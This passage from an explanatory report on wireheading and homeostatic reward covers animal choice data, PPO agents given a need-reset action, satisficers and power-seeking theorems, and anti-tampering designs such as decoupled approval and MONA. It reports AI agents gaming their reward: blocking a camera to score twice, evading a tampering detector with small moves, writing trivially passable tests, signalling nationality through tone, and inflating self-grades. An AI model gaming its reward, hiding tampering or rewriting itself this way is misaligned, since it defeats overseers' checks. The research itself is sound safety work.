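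The mice chose food or water for a run of choices and then switched suddenly. They didn't get stuck, satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, or alternate regularly. When hunger and thirst were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time. That choice predicted the next one better than the mouse's needs did. Across 22 sessions with 15 mice, run lengths fitted a constant 6% or so chance of switching after each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices.

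Richman and colleagues explain this with a model in which the animal's state moves around a landscape with one valley for food and another for water. Hunger and thirst deepen these valleys rather than pushing the animal directly from one goal to the other, and random noise determines when it switches. The model predicts that a mouse should be more likely to switch the longer it waits between choices, even if its needs stay the same, and the data matched this prediction.

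They also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in many parts of the brain. In the second before the smell arrived, when the mouse couldn't know that a choice was coming, about a fifth of these neurons carried information about its next choice. Just before a switch, this activity predicted the choice less well, as if the ball were near the ridge.

Noise could also free the trapped agent in the toy model. Food leads by 0.2 but needs a lead of 0.3, so a random jolt of 0.1 would be enough. If such a jolt has a 5% chance of happening at each step, fewer than one agent in twenty would still be at the lever 60 steps after the need for food reached its maximum. Those that escaped would eat for three steps and then return to the lever until another jolt came, so their survival would depend on how long they could last between meals. In the model that Richman and colleagues propose, an animal gets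 stuck in one valley if there is too little noise and switches constantly if there is too much.

### Dividing time without making a choice

Karin and Alon (2022), in *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system*, describe an animal that divides its time between rewards without comparing them. They took the idea from bacteria, which find food by swimming in random directions and continuing for longer when the concentration of food is rising.

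In their model, dopamine rises when expected reward increases and falls when it decreases. More dopamine makes the animal move faster. An animal that wanders at random therefore speeds up when heading towards a reward and slows down when heading away, so it gradually drifts towards rewarding places. Dopamine responds to the logarithm of expected reward, so a rise from 1 to 2 has the same effect as a rise from 10 to 20.

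This leads to a simple prediction for the time spent at two places:

time at place 1 / time at place 2 = (R₁/R₂)^β

R₁ and R₂ are the expected rewards, and β is the size of dopamine neurons' response to reward, divided by their baseline firing rate. In recordings from mice, both are about 5 spikes per second, so β is about 1. If one place has three times the expected reward of the other, the animal should spend 75% of its time there. With β at 0.8, it would spend 71%. With β at 10, which is roughly the lower limit for the gut bacterium *E. coli*, it would spend almost all its time there.

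Psychologists have long known this pattern as the matching law and have found it in many species, usually with β close to 1 or slightly below. Karin and Alon also point out that mice lacking a certain cannabinoid receptor have a β about 30% lower than normal, and that these mice's dopamine neurons respond more weakly relative to baseline, as the model predicts. The formula has the same mathematical form as the one Breton and colleagues fitted to the time rats spent working for stimulation.

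If stimulation were worth nine times as much as food, an animal that followed this rule would still spend 10% of its time on food, which might keep it alive. If the animal could make stimulation worth a million times as much as food, it would spend only about a millionth of its time on food. Matching therefore limits the effect of a strong reward but gives little protection against an extreme one.

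These figures are only illustrations. Researchers usually observe matching when each place runs out of reward and refills after a random delay, so the animal has a reason to check both. A stimulation lever, however, delivers reward on every press. Karin and Alon's model also leaves out changes in hunger, and they expect it to work alongside planning and other ways of pursuing goals.

### A theory of digital addiction

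*Neural Reward Processing in Digital Addiction* (Makarewicz, Recław and colleagues, 2026) applies the same picture to people who can't stop using social media, games or video feeds, but draws rewarding activities as peaks instead of valleys. Ordinary life offers several peaks of similar height, such as company, learning, exercise and rest. Digital platforms deliver frequent, unpredictable, easy rewards, which may raise one peak far above the others. A person's behaviour then becomes less varied and the habit harder to break.

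They summarise the risk in an index:

instability ∝ (reward sensitivity × digital reward exposure) / behavioural variability

Suppose two people both score 0.8 for sensitivity and 0.9 for exposure. The first has a variety of activities and scores 0.6 for variability, while the second scores 0.3. Their index values are 1.2 and 2.4. Makarewicz and colleagues stress that the index is a rough guide to how the factors might interact, not a diagnostic score. They illustrate it with 100 simulated users, but the results aren't evidence for the theory because it was built into the simulation.

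They also say that nobody has demonstrated attractors in digital addiction, and they call their terms "theoretical organizing concepts". Their theory is therefore a set of hypotheses, including that rewards should become more frequent before behaviour narrows, and that limiting notifications should restore variety. They propose tracking the phone use of 200 to 500 people for 6 to 12 months, and say that it would count against the theory if behaviour narrowed before rewards became more frequent.

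Those predictions don't distinguish attractors from ordinary learning. Someone who picks the most rewarding activity would also use a phone more when it became more rewarding, and less after turning off notifications. More specific predictions are that behaviour should change abruptly at a threshold, that people should recover more slowly from disruptions as they approach it, and that the habit may persist after the conditions that produced it have gone.

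### Telling attractors from value comparison

Alternating between activities is weak evidence for attractors. *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility* reports that male fruit flies switch between these activities when several drives compete. The researchers think the flies are satisfying one drive after another, but they note that drives might also fade at different speeds, or general arousal might affect each behaviour differently.

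A better test is whether the animal's choice depends on its recent history. Suppose the pull of stimulation stays at 0.5 while an experimenter slowly raises and then lowers an animal's hunger. An agent that always follows the stronger pull would switch at 0.5 in both directions. The toy agent would leave the lever only when hunger reached 0.8 and return only when it fell to 0.2. Between those points, two equally hungry toy agents could behave differently, depending on what each was doing before.

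An agent that compared values could behave the same way if switching took effort, such as a long walk. Richman and colleagues' results make this explanation less likely, because their mice stuck with their last choice even though both spouts were within easy reach.

Experimenters can also disturb the brain and see whether it returns to its previous state. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, simulated a decision with two attractors, using the equation

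dx/dt = 2x − 0.6x³ + 0.1

Here x is one dimension of the brain's state, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The attractors are at about 1.85 and −1.80, and the border between them is at about −0.05. If a disturbance moves the state from 1.85 to 0.2, the state returns to the attractor it started from. If the disturbance moves it to −0.2, the state goes to the other attractor and stays there after the disturbance ends.

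Without disturbances, this two-attractor system can produce the same activity as a system with one attractor or one that accumulates evidence along a line. Tolle and colleagues' method distinguished all three when the simulated data included disturbances. A simpler version that assumed linear dynamics merged the two attractors into one, even with those data. To tell these systems apart, researchers therefore need an experiment that includes disturbances and a model that allows for more than one attractor.

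Richman and colleagues used ten seconds of light to make hungry mice thirsty. Sometimes the mice switched from food to water, and sometimes the light had no effect. When they switched, they tended to keep choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. We would expect this if eating and drinking were separate attractors, though some of the artificial thirst may have outlasted the light.

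The timing and accuracy of choices may also help identify competing attractors. *Harmonic Theory of Behavior* (2026) models movement towards targets and shows that a landscape with two valleys can make an agent commit earlier but choose the worse target more often. The brain may also have separate controls for leaving a goal. *A subcortical switchboard for perseverative, exploratory and disengaged states* reports that activating one group of cells drew thirsty mice away from a task that earned them water and towards unrelated ports. A sudden switch could therefore come from a signal to leave, without any change in the valleys.

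The two accounts can also overlap. *Multi-Agent Recurrent Rendezvous Using Drive-Based Motivation* (2021) uses attractors as a continuous version of picking the option with the highest value. In an animal, learned values might set the depth of each attractor's valley, while the landscape determines when the animal moves between valleys.

The accounts predict different behaviour when an animal at a stimulation lever is interrupted. Suppose the lever's pull is a constant 0.6 and the animal's need for food is 0.5. An experimenter briefly blocks the lever, and the animal starts to eat. If it simply compares values, it should go back as soon as the lever works again. An animal that behaved like the toy agent would keep eating until its need for food had fallen to 0.3.

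## Why a bounded reward can still be wireheaded

Homeostatic reward, which an agent gets for moving its needs closer to their set points, seems to have some built-in protection against wireheading, because an agent can't relieve more need than it has. If it starts with a drive of 0.75, faking relief can give it a total reward of at most 0.75, however often it does so. Any task that gives more reward should be the better choice.

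### The most that relief can pay

The reward at each step is the fall in drive. If D₀ is the drive at the start and Dₙ the drive after n steps, the total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ

In this telescoping sum, every drive between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels out. Since drive can't fall below zero, the total can't exceed D₀.

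Needs that grow back don't raise this limit. Suppose an agent with a drive of 0.75 presses a button that clears all its needs, which gives it a reward of 0.75. Its needs then grow until its drive is 0.05, which gives it a reward of −0.05. Pressing again gives it 0.05 and brings the total back to 0.75. A thousand more presses would still leave the total at 0.75.

With discounting, the drives in between no longer cancel completely. The agent pays D₁ when it arrives at that level of drive, but gets back only γD₁ when it leaves one step later, so it loses (1 − γ)D₁. The total becomes

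D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²Dₙ₋₁) − γⁿ⁻¹Dₙ

This is Keramati and Gutkin's formula for an episode that ends after n steps. Every term subtracted from D₀ is zero or positive, so the limit is the same.

### Agents that could reset their needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026), Chase Metoyer tested whether this limit protects an agent that learns by PPO. The agents trained on two small grid puzzles. In DoorKey, they had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, they had 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Faster solutions gave a higher reward. Solving DoorKey in 17 steps, for example, gave about 0.98.

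Metoyer also gave the agents three needs: to see new views, to pick something up, and to open something. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slightly at every step, up to a maximum of 1. Drive was the sum of their squares, so it started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The needs were a good guide to the puzzle, because picking up the key and opening the door each relieved one of them.

The agents had seven possible actions, one of which normally did nothing. In half of the DoorKey runs below, Metoyer made this action reset all three needs to zero. The table shows how many runs learned to solve the puzzle reliably.

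| Puzzle | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

PPO estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. Normalisation, a common setting, rescales these differences to a standard size within each small batch of experience.

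Agents with the reset solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%, and they usually wandered until time had almost run out. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on 200 layouts, they earned 93–96% of the maximum possible relief and almost nothing from the puzzle.

### Solving the puzzle would have paid more

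The agents could have earned more by solving the puzzle. An episode that doesn't solve it earns no task reward, so it can't be worth more than 0.75. Metoyer calculated what solving was worth by finding the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts per puzzle and adding up its task and relief rewards. At the growth rates in the table, the best solutions that used the reset earned at least 1.46 on every layout.

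These solutions used the reset once or twice. The first use, at the start, collected 0.75 immediately, and a second use, just before the goal, cleared the need that had grown on the way. So even an ideal agent would wirehead a little, but it would also solve the puzzle. In a simplified DoorKey, the reset added only 0.012 to the best possible total when needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew faster, because picking up the key and opening the door would have relieved the needs anyway.

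The argument for solving DoorKey is less simple when needs grow very fast. At a growth rate of 1/20 per step, which no agent with the reset faced, the shortest route earned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 layouts. But dropping the key and picking it up again along the way raised the total to at least 0.97 on every layout.

Some agents without the reset learned a useless version of this trick, which Metoyer calls farming. They spent the episode dropping the key and picking it up again, and never reached the goal. With normalisation on, no DoorKey runs ended this way at a growth rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. At 1/20, the farmers' reward from their needs was negative, between −1.27 and −1.54 per episode, because they kept relieving one need while the other two rose almost to the maximum.

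These failures therefore come from how the agents learned, not from what the reward favours. Metoyer suggests an explanation for the failure with the reset but hasn't tested it. An agent that picks its actions at random uses the reset on one step in seven, or about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode. This keeps its needs low and earns it most of the available relief, so the needs no longer guide it towards the key and the door. Reaching the goal becomes a rare event among many small rewards and penalties, and the learning rule may give it too little weight.

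The training records fit this account. In 79 of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically first doing so after about 27,000 of its 2 million training steps. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal but later failed, only seven had begun to learn the puzzle and then got worse, while Metoyer had predicted at least 16. So the reset mostly stopped agents from learning the puzzle, and rarely drew them away from what they had learned.

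### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then made the agents pay each time they used the reset, in DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation on.

| Price per reset | Runs that solved the puzzle | Share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

The first reset relieves a drive of 0.75, but later resets relieve much less, which may be why a penalty of 0.1 per reset was enough. Ten steps after a reset, each need has grown to about 0.06, so another reset is worth only about 0.012. An agent that acted at random and used the reset 91 times per episode would lose about 0.9 per episode at a penalty of 0.01, and about 9 at a penalty of 0.1. This may explain why the results changed so sharply between those two penalties.

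Metoyer had expected only three of the 20 runs to solve the puzzle at 0.1. All 20 did, although seven still used the reset at least once per episode on average. They also learned more slowly than agents without the reset, averaging a 60% success rate over all of training, compared with 90%.

With the reset, agents with needs also did worse than agents with only the task reward. In DoorKey with normalisation on, agents with only the task reward solved the puzzle in 11 of 20 runs. Adding slowly growing needs raised this to 20, and adding the reset as well lowered it to 1. In KeyCorridor, agents with only the task reward succeeded in all 20 runs, while agents with needs and the reset always failed. This comparison isn't possible in DoorKey with normalisation off, because agents there never learned from the task reward alone.

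Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments, and nine of the 23 failed, including several about farming. Metoyer expected farming in 12 of 20 KeyCorridor runs when needs grew fastest, but it didn't last in any of them. Metoyer also hypothesised that agents got stuck farming because they discovered it before they found the goal. Starting them in the same room as the goal early in training should then have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 runs still ended in it, compared with 9 of 20 without this change. The prediction that the reset would stop agents from solving the puzzles held for both, and the effect in KeyCorridor was stronger than Metoyer had expected.

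The experiment's main weakness is that Metoyer used only two small puzzles and one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout. One setting rewards an agent for varying its choices, which could matter a lot for agents whose choices stayed almost random. The reset was also always one action away, which may not be true of a real reward channel. Metoyer calculated the value of solving a puzzle for an agent that can see the whole grid, but the agents in the experiment saw only a seven-by-seven patch.

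### Wireheading or failed learning?

The trained agents with the reset still chose almost at random in DoorKey, so "wireheading" seems too strong a word. They used the reset on 6–10% of steps when needs grew slowly, below the 14% expected by chance, and on 19–27% when needs grew faster. Metoyer therefore concludes more cautiously that PPO fails to learn the task and adjusts its use of the reset to how fast the needs grow.

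A low reset rate doesn't show that the agents were indifferent to the reset, since slowly growing needs require fewer resets. The agents also raised their reward signal by changing its inputs while the puzzle stayed unsolved, which is wireheading in this report's sense. Their behaviour also fits Majha and colleagues' definition of wireheading, because it changed when they could alter their own needs.

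But most of the agents never learned how rewarding it was to solve the puzzle, so the results don't show that they preferred fake relief to solving it. This makes them different from the planner that heads straight for a tile that inflates its reward, and from the language models that grade themselves, for which an inflated grade was the most rewarding answer. If agents learned to make a long detour to reach the reset, that would be more convincing evidence of a preference.

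The result is probably best treated as a learning failure caused by an opportunity to wirehead, rather than as a preference for the reset. The puzzle remains unsolved either way, but the distinction matters for choosing a remedy. A higher reward for the goal would help an agent that had compared the two options and preferred the reset, though it might do little for one that hardly ever reached the goal.

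### Snakes that ate a drug

An earlier experiment had a similar ambiguity. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) trained agents to play Snake, a game in which a snake grows each time it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. An ordinary seed gave 20 points and made the snake one cell longer. In some versions, the board also had a "drug" that gave more points immediately but made the snake much longer.

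The total reward is bounded here too, because the snake starts with four cells on a 64-cell board and can grow by only 60.

| Version | Points per drug | Cells added per drug | Points if drugs fill all 60 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0 | – |
| Weaker drug | 30 | 4 | 450 |
| Stronger drug | 120 | 8 | 900 |

Filling the board with seeds would earn 1,200 points, so eating drugs gives up later reward for a larger immediate one. Behzadan and colleagues call this addictive behaviour. After 22,000 rounds of training, the agents with no effective drug scored highest. The other two groups ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

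The lower scores may not come from addiction. The drugs also made the game more difficult, because a longer snake is harder to steer. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have settled into a mediocre strategy that more exploration would have improved. They also derived a condition that would guarantee addiction and chose the stronger drug to satisfy it. The condition requires (k − 1)/γ to be greater than 60, where k is the ratio of a drug's reward to a seed's. With k at 6 and γ at 0.9, the value is only about 5.6, so addiction isn't guaranteed.

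The drug was also part of the game, and eating it didn't alter the scoring system, so this was at most reward hacking. The experiment is an early example of extra reward leaving agents worse off, but it is weak evidence that bounded rewards lead to wireheading.

### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

Better learning would fix the problem in DoorKey, because an agent that understood its rewards would solve the puzzle. But a highly capable agent with a bounded goal might cause different problems. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that is content once its expected score reaches a target. If its target is nine paperclips, for example, being 90% sure that it has made ten is enough.

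Suppose the agent hasn't reached its target yet and can rewrite its own code. A maximiser with the same abilities would do at least as well on average, because it never passes up a better option. The agent may therefore find it easier to turn itself into a maximiser than to work out a complicated plan. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid this, since exceeding the target also meets the goal.

A commenter on the essay gives an example in which a satisficer would have to change itself to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would take the ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which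 meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

This depends on where the limit applies. Sally's limit is on the expected number of paperclips, so she would also be content with a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 paperclips, which averages ten. If the limit applied to the paperclips themselves, any beyond nine would be worthless to her. That gamble would then be worth only 0.009, and on the game show she would expect 8.5 whether or not she rewrote herself. Homeostatic reward is closer to this second kind of limit. Armstrong agrees that such an agent has no need to become a maximiser, but only because it already maximises a bounded quantity.

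Another commenter proposes a target with a ceiling, in which the agent scores 1 if it expects between eight and eleven paperclips and 0 otherwise. This agent has a reason not to become a paperclip maximiser, because it would overshoot. A set point works the same way, but only for the quantity it regulates. A thirsty agent has a reason not to drink too much, but none to avoid building a machine that pumps a lake dry, as long as it can stop drinking when it has had enough. Commenters also warn that building a helper that gathers resources without limit may be an easy way to satisfy a modest goal, and that the helper might carry on afterwards.

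An agent with several needs may find such plans less attractive, because getting as much as possible of one thing can ruin the supply of another. Armstrong answers that an agent with several targets is equivalent to a satisficer with one, because it can track whichever target it is furthest from meeting and be content once that one is met. The commenter replies that the agent would find it much harder to maximise this combined target without also protecting things it doesn't care about, especially if it has hundreds of needs that overlap with ours. This is plausible, but it isn't reassuring about an agent with only three needs.

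### Guarding a need that is already met

An agent might also keep working after it has reached its target, to make sure that it has. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain than by stopping. Requiring only 99% certainty doesn't obviously help because, as *A Little Puzzle about Termination* points out, the agent can still doubt whether it is 99% sure.

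The gains from checking shrink quickly, though. Suppose the agent is 90% sure, success is worth 1, and each check reduces the chance of error to a tenth of what it was. The first check is worth 0.09, the second 0.009 and the third 0.0009. If the agent could gain 0.01 by spending the time on something else, it will stop after one check. If it has nothing else to do, it will keep checking forever and may collect resources for more checks. A small competing interest therefore has the same effect as the penalty for each reset in DoorKey.

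Needs that grow back give an agent another reason to guard its supplies. With Metoyer's three needs, drive can't exceed 3. If the agent lives forever, its total discounted reward is 0.75 if its drive falls to zero at once and stays there, and 0.75 − 3 = −2.25 if its needs go straight to the maximum and stay there. A permanently secure supply is therefore worth at most 3, and removing a 1% risk of losing it is worth at most 0.03. The agent wouldn't make large sacrifices to remove that risk, but it would remove it if it gained more reward than it lost by doing so, even if that did enormous harm to others.

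Adding a rule against falling below the target might make things worse. In the discussion of Armstrong's essay, one reply predicts that an agent with such a rule would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, so that no bad news could lower its expectations. This is the same failure as the cleaning robot closing its eyes, even though the agent's goal is modest rather than unlimited.

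### Satisficing and the tendency to stay alive

A satisficer may also tend to keep its options open. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In this example, either a ghost kills Pac-Man immediately, or he survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. An agent assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, in any of the six possible orders.

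A maximiser chooses death only if death is worth 10, which is true in two of the six orders, so it survives in four. A satisficer that picks at random between the outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0, and survives half the time in the other four. Its average chance of survival over all six is (2 × 1 + 4 × ½)/6, or two-thirds, the same as the maximiser's.

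Settling for less doesn't make the agent more willing to die, because two of the three outcomes require it to stay alive. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this for many ways of making decisions, including quantilising when all the options start out equally likely. The result depends on being able to redirect the agent from one outcome to another by changing its goals. If an agent can reach far more outcomes by staying alive and gaining resources, most variants of its goals will favour doing so.

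This applies to agents that choose among outcomes rather than act at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between driving to a random destination and turning a steering wheel at random. Metoyer's agents mostly acted at random, but a more capable satisficer could choose an outcome and work out what achieving it would require.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticises an earlier theorem by Turner and others that relies on the same kind of counting. Suppose a designer replaces the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it counts sheep. The counting argument implies that most goals would favour going there, which would give the designer an easy way to make agents harmless. But if the agent sees that all these states are much the same, we can infer little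 about what it will do from the number of states.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent by reshuffling its goals. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her doesn't hold that preference just by luck, and adding blackmail and murder to the options wouldn't make them more likely to choose a crime. Similarly, if a designer really has given an agent a need for half a litre of water a day, the number of other goals it might have had is irrelevant. The theorem is more relevant if the designer isn't sure what training has taught the agent to want. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world.

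Knowing that power would help an agent may not be enough to predict what it will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but proves that no notion of power that is useful in this way can rank all the options an agent might face. Power's usefulness is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that wants half a litre of water a day would gain very little from that much power, but it might still take the power if doing so made its water slightly safer and had no drawbacks.

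## Designing reward systems that resist wireheading

Limiting the reward doesn't stop an agent from tampering with it, as Metoyer's grid agents showed. Designers can also change what the agent does with its reward, where its feedback comes from, how much each need counts at a given moment, or which part of the system sets the goals. Each change blocks a different route to wireheading, though most of the evidence comes from small simulations.

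### Reward as evidence

In value reinforcement learning, which Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, the agent uses reward as evidence of which outcomes the designer wants, rather than as the quantity to maximise. If the agent tampered with its reward, it would lose that evidence.

The agent starts with a list of candidate utility functions and a probability for each, but this alone doesn't stop it from wireheading. Suppose a chess agent can either reach a neutral position, which it knows is worth 0, or lose. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth 1. If it loses on purpose and fixes its sensor to report 1, the only candidate that fits the evidence is the one that values losing at 1. The agent foresees that it will then be certain that losing is worth 1, so it prefers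 this plan to the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

They solve this by comparing two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent's sensor will report a reward of r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability, according to the candidates, that s is really worth r. The agent may take an action only if

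B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action could lead to. If the agent loses with its sensor stuck at 1, B(1 | s) is 1 but C(1 | s) is only one-third, so the rule forbids the plan. If it loses with an honest sensor, the two predictions agree, and losing is worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓. The agent therefore prefers the neutral position.

For any action that the rule allows, the value simplifies to

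V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where the sum covers every state s and every candidate u. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. It can still learn from reward, because the rule only stops it from choosing in advance what it will learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't make you more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes would break the rule.

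The agent could instead judge everything by its present beliefs, much as in current-reward-function optimisation. But Everitt and Hutter expect that such an agent would avoid learning so that its future selves keep pursuing the same goals.

They tested the rule in a toy model with 20 states, which combined five situations with four kinds of sensor: accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. A reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent used two states with accurate sensors to work out the probabilities of ten candidate utility functions, then chose only among states that satisfied the rule. Under most settings, all the states that satisfied it had accurate sensors. Since both agents could pick any state, the experiment checks the mathematics but doesn't test a learner that has to find its way to a state.

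The method's main attraction is that the designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering. The designer must still supply candidates whose predictions match the sensor's readings whenever the sensor is accurate. Some of these candidates might also assign value to a high reading for its own sake, like the camera hypothesis in Cohen's magic-box argument, and the designer would have to exclude them.

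The rule is also so strict that a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the sensor would rule out an otherwise harmless action. Outside a toy model, it might rule out every action. The proof assumes that at least one action is always allowed, and it covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether the two predictions could match on average instead of in every possible state.

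### Rating an action the agent didn't take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) replace reward with *approval*, a rating of how good an action is given its later consequences. Because the rating already accounts for those consequences, the agent needs to maximise only the next rating, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

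At each step, a decoupled agent draws two actions from its policy. It performs one and asks the user to rate the other, and it learns only from that rating. Suppose a robot is equally likely to clean or to press a button that adds 10 to the next rating, whichever action is being rated. Without the button's effect, the user would rate cleaning 1 and pressing the button 0.

| What the user rates | Average rating of cleaning | Average rating of pressing |
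|---|---|---|
| The action the robot took | 1 | 10 |
| A separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

In the second row, the button raises both averages by 5, so cleaning still averages 1 more. Uesato and colleagues prove that the effect of tampering cancels out, on average, when it adds the same amount to every rating. Their proofs cover a policy-gradient method and a version of Q-learning, which learns a value for each action.

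The method can fail if tampering raises the ratings of one action more than others. If pressing the button made the user like button-pressing, and so added 10 only to ratings of that action, the average ratings would be 1 for cleaning and 5 for pressing, and the robot would learn to press. But if it pressed on fewer than one step in ten, the average bonus would be less than 1 and cleaning would still have the higher average. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work under this kind of tampering if the agent rarely tries it.

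Researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The world stored each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agents could push or throw.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
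| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Standard, with reward out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had no reason to tamper, so its 6% probably reflects accidents. The decoupled policy-gradient agent had the same rate. But most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from approval and short-sightedness, and decoupling made a smaller difference. Agents with ordinary approval tampered when they happened to pass the blocks but didn't go out of their way to do so.

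The penalty failed even though the detector had caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that people could give equally good ratings. Decoupling may make good ratings harder to give, because the user has to judge what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action.

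### Short-sighted agents and far-sighted overseers

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", keeps the approval and the short horizon but drops the separate query. The method is meant to prevent harmful multi-step plans, even if the overseer wouldn't recognise them as harmful.

One test of MONA uses a small grid where the agent should push a single box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. If pushing in one box takes 10 steps, and blocking the camera and pushing in two takes 30, the total rewards are 0.9 and 1.7. An ordinary agent learns to block the camera because of the reward that comes later. A MONA agent gets no credit for later rewards, so it blocks the camera only if the overseer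 approves of that step.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed the contrast between the ordinary agent and the MONA agent using the original team's published results. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues found similar effects in language models. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, and its programs did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones.

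In another task, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to grant the loan using only the summary. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality in its summaries, while the MONA model didn't. But when approval came from letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision, the model being trained learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen model. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step seems sensible to the overseer, not on the outcome.

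This limits what the agent can discover. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once made a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think the loss in performance isn't yet justified.

In the camera test, the overseer's approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced it with two classifiers, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted cheating, and used the difference as approval. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to do either. A classifier that predicts cheating also needs examples of cheating, which reduces MONA's advantage.

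MONA doesn't help when an agent can cheat in a single action. The language models that graded themselves could just output a high grade. Africa and Ting prove that if inflating the grade always earns 1, and honest work earns at most 0.8 on average, then inflating beats honest work by at least 0.2 for any γ. The cleaning robot with γ at 0.4 behaved well only because tampering took three steps. The more direct solution here is to leave the model's own grade out of its reward. Africa and Ting warn that even then, a model that understood how people use its grades might inflate them for other reasons, such as to influence whether its developer releases it.

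### Several limited needs

Another approach is to make successful tampering less rewarding. Suppose a household robot needs battery charge, clean rooms and repairs, and each need has a deficit of 0.6. Its drive is the sum of the squared deficits, which starts at 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, and it earns reward by reducing that drive. Faking a full battery earns 0.36, which leaves 0.72 to gain from the other two needs. If its reward were instead an unlimited sum of points, one corrupted counter could outweigh everything else.

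Faking the satisfaction of a need is also risky. A robot that makes its battery gauge falsely read full may run out of power before it finishes cleaning, so a far-sighted robot has a reason to keep the gauge accurate.

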